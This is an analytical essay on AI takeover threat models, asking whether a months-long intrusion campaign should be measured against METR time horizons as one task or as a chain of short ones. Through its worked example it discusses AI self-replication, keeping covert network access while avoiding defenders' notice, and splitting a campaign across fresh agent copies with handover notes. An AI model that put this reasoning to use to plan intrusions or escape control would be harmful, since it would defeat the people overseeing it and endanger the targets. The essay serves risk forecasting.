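# Whether a months-long operation in an AI takeover scenario counts as one task or a chain of short ones

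## What is compared when a scenario step is set against a time horizon?

An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could gain power that people cannot take back from them. Most such scenarios have several stages, called scenario steps. For example, AI systems might copy themselves onto computers outside their developer's control, break into a network and keep their access for months, or build up money and servers while avoiding notice. Some steps would take human experts months of work. Judging whether an AI system could carry one out requires a measure of how much work the system can finish unaided. The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

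METR measures the time horizons of AI agents. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act on a computer. The model issues a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. So an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

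Time is an odd measure of difficulty, since some hard tasks are quick. The interviewer Daniel Filan raised this with David Rein of METR in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast episode recorded in September 2025. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a few minutes for someone who knows how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics but stumbled over errands, and the difference is something like the number of actions a task requires, which Rein conceded is hard to define precisely. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a plain-language account of the method, likewise attributes agents' failures more to trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than to a lack of skill at any single one. The measure is therefore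 tempting to apply to takeover scenarios, whose steps are long sequences of actions.

### From timed experts to a horizon

The procedure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the longer ones, writing code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average were timed doing most of the tasks, and the researchers estimated times for the rest.

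When several people finish a task, its length is the geometric mean of their times. If three experts take two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8). The ordinary average would be 4.7 hours, because it is pulled up more by the slowest time. The calculation leaves out failed attempts.

Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

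p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, p is the agent's chance of success, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from one hour to two lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount as doubling it from ten hours to twenty.

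Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of five tasks, which take experts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and succeeds 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2 times. The results are symmetrical around the four-hour task, so the fitted curve crosses 50% there, and the agent's 50% horizon is four hours. With logarithms to base 2, β is about 0.73, which means that each doubling of a task's length roughly halves the odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the task's length must be halved about twice from four hours. The 80% horizon on the fitted curve is 65 minutes. The gap is similar or slightly larger for real agents: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

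If the odds of success halve exactly with each doubling of task length, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t), which is useful for rough estimates.

A 50% time horizon partly reflects which tasks of a given length an agent can do at all, so it doesn't imply an even chance of success on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with only some of the failures.

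In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An agent's advance from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than the next tenfold advance, to five hours. The result supports the straight-line assumption for long tasks, but only over the lengths that the tasks cover, and a step that takes months is well outside them.

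The human times are also imprecise. In a pseudonymous re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual experts would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so such errors barely affect the estimated pace of growth.

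A task's length also depends on who is timed. METR times experts who have no prior context on the task, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried agents on real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If a scenario writer relies on a veteran intruder's estimate of how long a campaign takes, the same campaign could be several times longer on METR's scale.

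### The one-month mark

Forecasters compare scenario steps with time horizons because the horizon follows a fairly steady trend, and scenarios have no comparable measure. Once forecasters assign a length to a step, they can estimate when the trend will reach it. METR made a similar comparison in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It named two precursors of a takeover: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. On a deliberately aggressive projection, OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours 25 minutes within six months, and METR thought most ways of calculating the figure would give less than 20 hours. It judged that level too low for either precursor.

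However, the report did not estimate the length of rogue replication in hours, so it compared a measured time horizon with a judgement about rogue replication. It based that judgement on reliability, since agents would probably still fail more than half the time on tasks above 20 hours, and on the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and a real world in which police and fraud investigators would work against the agents.

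Kwa and colleagues had earlier chosen one month as the target for their extrapolation, counting it as 167 working hours because people cannot work 24 hours a day. One reason was the researcher Richard Ngo's 2023 proposal to describe an AI system by the time a human would need to match it. In Ngo's sense, a "one-month AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task, and would therefore surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The other reason was that new employees start to generate value after roughly a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the context of a job as they do.

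Neither reason concerns takeover. The paper's introduction does name dangers, including the autonomous development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and self-replication and adaptation outside human control. But it links them to the one-month mark in only one cautious sentence, which says it cannot rule out that a system capable of one-month tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society, perhaps with the ability to do catastrophic harm. The paper does not estimate how long replication or weapons development would take an expert. A month is a sensible round mark for economic usefulness, but a forecaster who treats it as the length of a takeover step is adding an assumption that the paper does not make. The paper also points out that the mark applies only to software tasks.

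### Working time and calendar time

When a scenario describes an operation as "taking months", it usually means calendar time. A time horizon is measured in working time, the hours an expert would spend on the task. An intruder who plants a piece of malicious code and waits two months for somebody to install it may have worked for only an afternoon. In the SolarWinds case, intruders tested code inside a software company's product in October 2019, customers downloaded the infected updates the following spring, and the intrusion was discovered in December 2020. We can't tell from those fourteen months alone how many hours of work the operation took.

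The agent's own running time is another quantity, which people often confuse with the horizon. In a January 2026 note, METR described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, and said it is not how long an AI can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run may even be a bad sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a run's length partly reflects the agent's errors. In its recurring example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything in the outside world, and one of those was a message to the wrong person.

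There are coarse estimates of how much working time serious intrusions take. RAND, an American research organisation, consulted experts in security and AI and sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" categories in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research know-how. Each category covers operations up to roughly the size stated in the table below. The last column converts these descriptions into hours, using a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year, and counting "several days" as three to five, "several weeks" as three to eight, "several months" as three to six and "years" as two to five.

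| Category | People | Duration | Budget | Rough total of working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 | 24–40 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 | 120–320 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | several months | up to $1 million | 5,000–10,000 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 | a year | up to $10 million | 200,000 |
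| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion | 4–10 million |

These totals cannot be compared directly with a time horizon, because METR's measure concerns labour in series, one hour after another. Ten people who work for three months put in about 5,000 hours between them, but none of them works more than about 500. The categories also differ in more than labour. OC3 attackers other than insiders start with major attack infrastructure, and the two state-level categories have legal cover and access to intercepted communications. No number of expert hours is an obvious substitute for that cover or access. RAND also notes that most advanced state-linked intruders persist for years before anyone discovers them, but those years are again calendar time.

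### A campaign of 480 hours

The example used from here on is an intrusion campaign that needs 480 hours of expert work, or twelve 40-hour weeks. The work includes studying the target, getting in, moving through the network, securing lasting access and copying out what the intruder wants. In total hours, the campaign falls between RAND's OC2 and OC3. It is about as much work as one member of a ten-person OC3 team would do in three months. In line with METR's way of timing tasks, the hours are those of a competent professional who is new to the target. They may be spread over any number of calendar months.

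This section compares the campaign with an agent that has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, an assumed figure that doesn't describe any particular model. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The percentages below use the rough rule p = h / (h + t), and those for longer tasks extrapolate well beyond anything METR has tested.

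The **one-task count** compares the whole length of the step with the horizon. The campaign is 480 hours long and the agent's horizon is 40 hours, so the campaign is twelve times as long as the horizon. Under the rule, the agent's chance of success is 40/520, or about 8%.

The **chain count** treats the campaign as a series of short tasks, or links, and compares each link with the horizon. Between links there may be a checkpoint, a point where finished work is checked and saved, so that a failed link can be tried again. The result depends on how finely one cuts. If each of the twelve weeks is a link, every link sits exactly at the agent's horizon and is an even bet. Sixty eight-hour days make sixty links, each a fifth of the horizon, and the agent's chance on any one of them is about 83%. (The chance of getting through all sixty is another matter, and depends on what happens after a failure.)

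The **longest-stretch count** uses only the longest part of the step that cannot be split. Suppose the campaign divides cleanly into days except for one 80-hour stretch, in which the intruder has to build a tool for an unfamiliar system and every repair depends on what earlier ones revealed. The count then compares 80 hours with the 40-hour time horizon, which gives about a one-in-three chance of success, and leaves out the other 400 hours.

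An agent's chance of success falls as a task gets longer, so the result depends on where the forecaster ends one task and begins the next. Depending on that choice, the task length compared with the 40-hour horizon can be 480, 80 or 8 hours for the same campaign.

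## What do the test suites count as one task?

In its guide to the time horizon, METR describes a task in its test suite as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. METR therefore counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It takes the same view of searching ten million words of text for specific items. Many people, or many copies of a model, could each do a piece of either job at the same time without any information about the rest.

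METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. Extra workers would not speed this up much, because each would first have to learn what the others had tried.

Suppose that 100 hours of the 480-hour campaign go into checking 500 servers for a known flaw, at twelve minutes a server. METR would count this as a twelve-minute task done 500 times, so the campaign's length should be cut to 380 hours. Under the rough rule, an agent with a 40-hour horizon then has a chance of just under 10%, up from 8%. This ignores failures on the servers, but an intruder can usually skip a server that gives trouble. The correction is large only when such work makes up most of the campaign. If it filled 400 of the 480 hours, the agent would face an 80-hour task and succeed about one time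 in three, the same result as under the longest-stretch count.

Most of the work in an intrusion builds on earlier work, though. What the intruder does on day twelve depends on what they found in the first eleven, so the campaign's sixty working days are not independent, and METR's rule doesn't stop a forecaster from counting them as one task. The rule also doesn't require a task to be indivisible. An experienced engineer could divide an eight-hour program into modules, specify how they fit together and give each one to a colleague. Doing that well takes thought, so the split isn't trivial and the program can stay in the suite as a single task. The rule excludes collections of unrelated work, but it doesn't settle how to count a series of jobs that build on one another and can still be handed over at sensible points. Most takeover steps seem to be of that sort.

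### What the long tasks are like

Until November 2026, METR measured horizons with a suite of 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that 157 of them come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, and five from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering challenges. The other 66 are software actions that take a person less than a minute.

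The suite has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision that brought the suite to this size, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None takes longer than 30 hours, according to a March note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026). The suite's evidence about long work therefore comes from 31 tasks that each take between one and four working days.

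Most of these task lengths are estimates, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if an expert gives up after ten hours, the task may well take more than ten. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account would raise agents' horizons by 28–47%.

On AXRP, Rein described two of the hardest tasks. In the first, an engineer has to work out how a neural network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, were scrambled, and then restore them. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well on tasks of this kind. The second uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The solver has to find two files with the same fingerprint by choosing the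 right published attack on the original algorithm and adapting it.

Rein said that the MD5 task perhaps requires more expertise than serial action, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a task's length roughly tracks the number of actions it needs. The number of actions a person takes is also a poor guide to the number an agent takes. METR explains that agents take fewer because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. So two ten-hour stretches of an intrusion could differ a lot in difficulty. Adapting a published attack may go quickly for a model that knows the literature, while ten hours of small steps through an unfamiliar network probably give it many more chances to go wrong.

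The measured horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. When METR enlarged the suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the changes in horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise. In the March note, METR called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

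Including more long tasks in a suite makes the estimate more precise. On the old suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. On the new suite, its horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to about twelve. That is still a wide range for a forecaster who wants to know whether a given stretch of work is longer or shorter than the horizon.

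### Clean tasks and a messy campaign

Every task in the suite comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores the attempt as a success or failure. The instructions contain what the solver needs. The solver has no manager to answer questions partway through and no client who might change the brief.

An intrusion campaign is only partly like this. A program can check whether the intruder has administrator rights on a machine, or whether a copied file is complete. It is much harder to check whether the defenders have noticed the intruder and are quietly watching. The instructions also can't be complete, because part of the job is finding out what the network looks like, and the people who run it may change it in the meantime.

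There is some evidence that these differences matter. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It has also found that they perform substantially worse under holistic scoring, which judges the work as a whole, than under scoring by an algorithm. In the January 2026 METR note on the horizon's limitations, Thomas Kwa gives another reason to expect lower performance outside the suite. Any task that software can grade can also serve as a training exercise, and developers train their models heavily on such exercises. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the developers do, which Kwa considers hard.

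Kwa calls speculation about the effects of a horizon of months or years "fraught". Every task in METR's suite is self-contained, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. In Kwa's example, an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the job with no feedback. METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so it can't tell from its data which interpretation is right, and different reasonable ways of extending the suite could give quite different trends.

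The objection is weaker for a lone intruder than for an office worker, because nobody needs to approve the intruder's plans. But an intruder may still have to deceive an employee over several messages, and the defenders are people who respond to what the intruder does. METR's horizon doesn't measure either, and the UK AI Security Institute tests multi-step attacks separately, on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

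### One horizon or several

An agent's horizon depends on the kind of work. In follow-up research, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use, which requires reading a screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa's note for METR attributes this gap to weaknesses such as poor perception. At the low end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

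If the same ratio held for an agent with a 40-hour horizon on software, its horizon for visual computer use would be between 24 minutes and an hour. One hour in a graphical administration panel would be at least as big an obstacle as 40 hours of programming. The ratio comes from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Still, the gap is a problem for any way of counting that compares working hours with a single horizon. A forecaster who treats the operation as a chain can at least give each link the horizon of its own domain. Treating it as one task means comparing all 480 hours with one horizon, which can hide an hour that is hard for an agent among many that are easy.

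Human time may also predict success less well outside software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary computer programs, sorts its tasks by how long a skilled user would need: under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, or over two hours. Tasks that take people longer generally take agents more steps and are harder for them, but many tasks that people find easy are also hard for agents because of what they must see and click. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends from software tasks carry over only partly to general computer use.

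Two further results support this. Fithian notes that METR found only a low correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, though price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. Kwa writes that this result remains unexplained. It is more troubling than the video result because the time horizon should apply best to software work.

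### Past thirty hours

Within METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall, except between two and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat. This flat stretch mostly affects estimates for older agents with horizons of 2–15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the flexible curve and the straight line nearly coincide. But the suite stops at 30 hours. Fithian sees no prior reason why longer tasks should follow the straight line, and sketches a hypothetical continuation beyond one day in which the curve changes slope again.

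In the campaign example, going from 40 hours to 480 takes about 3.6 doublings. If each doubling halves the agent's odds of success, as the rough rule assumes, its chance falls from 50% to 8%. If difficulty didn't increase over that range, the chance would stay at 50%. If each doubling instead cut the odds to a quarter, they would fall to 1 to 144, a chance below 1%. A forecaster can't determine from the 228 tasks which of these assumptions is right.

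METR has since added longer tasks. The update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment and colleagues concerns public models' ability to speed up AI research. It adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Current agents are thus close to the 40-hour horizon assumed for the campaign. The 3.6-month doubling time lies between METR's two estimates from the January suite, which were about 4.3 months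 for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely explanation is that developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

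Some decisions in a long intrusion have slow feedback of this kind. An intruder who has to choose between copying files now and waiting for better access may not learn for weeks whether the choice was right. Bad evaluation designs are weak evidence that agents would choose badly here, because the two skills may have little in common. But the results suggest that a work-week horizon on checkable tasks overstates what agents can do in the parts of a campaign where nothing confirms success for a long time. Dividing the campaign into shorter tasks would not help with those parts, because a decision that takes ten minutes can still take weeks to prove wrong.

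### Work that agents already split

METR's rule keeps the most easily divided work out of the suite, so a scenario step that divides well may be easier than its length suggests. Suppose an intruder has two 40-hour jobs. The first is to build a tool for an unfamiliar system, with no way to tell whether any part of it works until the end. The second is spread over five days, and each day's work needs only the previous day's result and produces something the intruder can test, such as a working login or an accurate map of part of the network. An agent would probably do better on the second job, because it could start each day with a short brief instead of a week's worth of notes, and an early mistake would show up before much else depended on it.

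It is hard to say how much better, because measuring the difference would require tasks that take humans equally long but vary in how well they divide into parts. METR excludes the clearest cases at one end of that range.

The advantage could also be smaller, because a tested agent is already free to split its own work. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its exchanges with the computer. For some models, the scaffold is a commercial coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex. The agent works through many steps, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it processes. It can write one part of a program, test it, save it and move on to the next. METR does not report how often agents work like this, but any success they gain from it is already included in the measured horizon. A forecaster who starts with a measured horizon of 40 hours, divides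 the campaign into day-long tasks and credits the agent with the full benefit of dividing it therefore counts part of that benefit twice.

The amount of double counting depends on how well agents divide their own work. If an agent already plans as well as any outside planner could, dividing the work for it in advance adds nothing, and the one-task count is fair for any step that divides about as well as the measured tasks do. An agent that works straight through without dividing the task would gain much more from having it divided in advance. Current agents presumably fall in between, and they may divide familiar programming work well but unfamiliar work badly.

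An attacker could also use methods that METR's tests do not account for, such as giving each link to a fresh copy of the model with its own budget, having a second model check the result, or running several attempts and keeping the best. METR launches six independent runs of each task, and a task that succeeds in only one of them counts as one success and five failures. The horizon therefore leaves out whatever an attacker would gain by picking the best of the six.

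That gain may be modest when the attempts are all alike. In the data that Fithian re-analysed, all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and the standard curve were right, this would have happened in only about 60%. An attacker would therefore usually have to change something between attempts, for example by cutting the link differently or telling the next copy what went wrong.

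## Why count a months-long operation as one task, and why as many?

In *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term* (2025), Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, treated an AI catastrophe as one task. Jurkovic defined a catastrophe as autonomous AI systems killing 100 million people or doing something worse, and thought it would probably take decades or centuries of skilled human labour, with one work-year, or 2,000 hours, as a lower bound. The best agents then had horizons of about two hours. Reaching 2,000 hours would take ten doublings, or five years at two doublings a year, so Jurkovic put the chance of reaching that horizon within six months at about 3%.

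A commenter under the post agreed that a catastrophe so soon was unlikely but rejected the reasoning, because AI systems can already do jobs that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction. The commenter proposed counting only the longest stretch of work that can't be split up, called the "irreducible time horizon", and doubted that any such stretch in a catastrophe would last a year. For example, a wave of coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world would require programming skill, unmonitored computing power, and the ability to follow a decent plan without blundering, but no single part obviously takes very long. The commenter guessed that an AI system with a reliable one-month horizon would be no more limited by time horizons than people are.

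These two readers of the same data compare the horizon with different lengths, one with a work-year and the other with a work-month. The difference mattered little when agents had two-hour horizons, but an agent with a 40-hour horizon is 5.6 doublings away from a work-year and only two from a work-month.

### A single result

The simplest reason to count a campaign as one task is that it has one result. If a scenario requires 60 days of access, an intruder who loses access on the last day has failed. METR scores its tasks the same way. A forecaster who counts the campaign as one task also doesn't need a theory of how its parts combine, because the measured success rate on long tasks already includes failures that arise between parts.

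Work with a single all-or-nothing result can still be divided into short tasks. People build a bridge span by span, even though it can't carry traffic until it is finished. An all-or-nothing result means that a mistake on day 59 can waste the earlier work, but it doesn't make that day's work longer or harder. Some campaigns also produce results along the way. If an intruder copies files in week six and the defenders shut the intruder out in week seven, the intruder still has the copies.

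A better argument is that early choices constrain late ones. Suppose the intruder relies on a stolen administrator account on day three, and by day 40 several other footholds depend on it. A fresh agent that starts on day 40 with a clear instruction to get into the backup servers wouldn't know why the account matters, so it might use the account carelessly and lose all the footholds that depend on it.

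Anson Ho (2025) of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, took this point to its extreme. Any job is in principle a long series of one-second tasks, but Ho calls it absurd to conclude that an AI system that could do every one-second task should be able to run the whole economy. Splitting up work makes each piece depend on context that its worker lacks. It also creates a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later success or failure. If a login fails on day 30, the cause could be a mistake that morning or a choice made on day 12, and someone who saw only day 30 can't tell which.

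Ho's example uses very short links, though, and the extra time that splitting the work takes depends on the length of each link. If each new worker needs four hours to read up on the campaign, an eight-hour link leaves only four hours for the work itself, so 480 hours of work need 120 links instead of 60. With 40-hour links, the number rises only from 12 to 14.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and works at METR, describes the same effect in software in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She thinks an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split up. Eight hours of work on a simple browser game is a little easier to split, but whoever writes the rules keeps needing to know how the graphics work. A month-long project can feasibly be split up, and may even benefit from a written design. Projects of several person-years should nearly always be split up. If Cotra is right,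 the argument from early choices is strong for the work within a day and weaker for the links between weeks.

### The planner's share

Someone still has to divide the operation into short tasks and combine the results. Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could carry out without understanding the whole might take two months. At that ratio, planning the 480-hour campaign would take 160 hours. Under the rough rule, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 20% chance of completing the planning, compared with 8% for the campaign as one task and 83% for a day-long link. Dividing the work would help, but the planning would become the new obstacle.

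But planning may take far less time than this. Ngo (2023) remarks in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that the best plans often take the form "try X, see what happens, iterate". There is some practical evidence too. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a software engineering post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two projects on which agents seem to have done between three and twelve months of useful work. Their initial guidance took the author one or two hours to write. If the campaign's plan needed 16 hours, the same agent would have a 71% chance of producing it.

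The post also contains evidence for the other side. Its author expects large gains from having a person advise the agents for 15 minutes every day or so, because the agents often make mistakes, such as losing sight of the bigger picture, that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. A try-and-see plan is especially exposed to this weakness because, although it is quick to write, somebody has to keep checking the results and revising it until the last day. An intruder might spend only 15 minutes a day on this, or 15 hours over the whole campaign, and still need to know most of the campaign's history each time.

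So the planning argument doesn't justify comparing all 480 hours with the horizon. It does suggest that planning, a small part of the work, continues through the whole operation, and that its difficulty depends more on how much the planner must know than on how many hours the planning takes. Written plans reduce that difficulty if they record the reasons for earlier choices as well as the choices.

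### Ngo's t-AGI

Richard Ngo's framework, the source of the term "one-month AGI", contains both ways of counting. Its general term is "t-AGI", where t is the time human experts get for each task. A one-minute AGI would beat them at short reading questions and simple photo editing, a one-hour AGI at exams and short articles, and a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals or developing new apps. A one-year AGI would beat them at basically everything. Ngo stops at one year because he thinks longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be divided into parts that don't require the full picture, though having it often helps people.

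Ngo counts work of up to a year as one task and treats anything longer as divisible. Cotra thinks that division already works well for month-long projects. The 480-hour campaign, at nearly three working months, falls between these thresholds, and neither author gives measurements showing where work becomes divisible. Ngo sets a late threshold because coherence over time, which means keeping goal, plan, knowledge and conduct consistent, is very hard. The longer an AI system works, the further it gets from the situations in its training, and practice on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time. Developers have since trained agents on much longer tasks than in 2023, so the argument about computing power and time is now weaker.

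A METR horizon of 40 hours doesn't make an agent a one-week AGI, because Ngo's term requires a system to beat experts across most cognitive work, while METR's agent only has to succeed half the time on a set of mostly software tasks. Ngo also has a notation for teams, which METR lacks. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. In this notation, the benchmark set by a criminal group of ten that works for three months would be three months and ten people, rather than 5,000 total hours of work.

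Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that what a person does during the month matters more than its length. Byrnes had once helped design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he could say at once how a weaker laser would affect the whole design. Ngo replied that the fair comparison is the whole month of research, which his framework already treats as a one-month task. Byrnes accepted that but pointed out that summarising a 10,000-page book is also a month's work, and he expected AI systems to manage it much sooner. Ngo agreed that AI systems would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, but he still expected them to do so closer together than one would otherwise think.

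An intrusion contains both kinds of work. Going through 10,000 pages of stolen documents and working out how an undocumented control system behaves might each take an expert 100 hours. The first resembles the book, and twenty agents could share it. The second resembles the lidar, because the useful product is the understanding that builds up in whoever does the work.

### Operations that no one person holds

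The case for counting a months-long operation as many short tasks starts from how people already work. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage and others would do the pieces, keeping good records so that none of them had to understand the whole project. A reader of Redwood Research's blog guessed that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks, and asked what a person would even do to "unblock" a complex week-long task if no such length existed.

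Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since projects with elaborate tracking systems still benefit a lot when everyone has a feel for the larger aim. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams do. Agents have also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' measured horizons would have suggested.

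Large human operations are stronger evidence than any of these projects. In RAND's top category of attackers, a thousand people work for years and put in millions of hours. Each person does only a tiny share of the work, and probably few know all of it. People also go home at night, take leave and change jobs. States can run such operations anyway, so an operation of four million hours doesn't need a single mind that could do four million hours of work.

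This shows that people can divide a long operation among themselves. It doesn't follow that agents that each start fresh could do the same, because an employee with a one-day assignment has usually been there for much longer than a day. On day 60 she remembers the previous 59, knows whom to ask about the odd server, and can tell her manager, who has also been there throughout, that today's assignment makes no sense. Her colleagues also catch many of the mistakes. A chain of agents needs some substitute for the managers, the memory and the colleagues, and experiments on handovers could measure how far written notes can replace them.

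A commenter on the Redwood Research post proposed a fairer comparison, in which an unlimited supply of people each work on the project for T hours and then leave for good. The smallest T that would let them finish is a measure of how long the task really is. The post's author replied with a stricter version that caps total labour at about a hundred times what the job would normally need. For the 480-hour campaign, that allows 48,000 hours, or 1,200 people working one week each.

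Human strangers working in turn could probably find weak servers, test passwords and map the network, since each of those jobs leaves a result that the next person can use. It is less clear that they could develop a sense of when the defenders were getting suspicious. Human strangers may also be a poor stand-in for AI agents. The Redwood author thinks that AI systems could become unusually good at leaving notes for one another, and that they are already much better than people at quickly absorbing a complicated situation from a written account.

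### When every link has a test

Steps in a chain are easier to trust when each has its own test of success. The Redwood post estimates that the 50% horizon for one class of software work is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, and possibly more than 100 times. The author had expected a factor of about four. This work is easy to check with few resources and needs few new ideas. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and carry on. A bad decision seldom ruins the work, because a later test exposes it.

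The commenter who proposed the relay of strangers thinks these tasks are shorter than they look. When a team copies an existing program, any newcomer can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves and fix the mismatch. Measured by the relay, a job that would take one person months may be only a few days or a week long. The commenter says the same of searching software for vulnerabilities, since different people can look in different places and then concentrate on the best leads. This matters for intrusions, which often begin with such a search.

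The same author also set agents to improve some already well-optimised AI research. The agents made a few days' to just over a week's progress, compared with three to twelve months' on the software projects. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. This is one person's judgement of a handful of projects, but the contrast supports the view that the kind of work matters more than its total hours.

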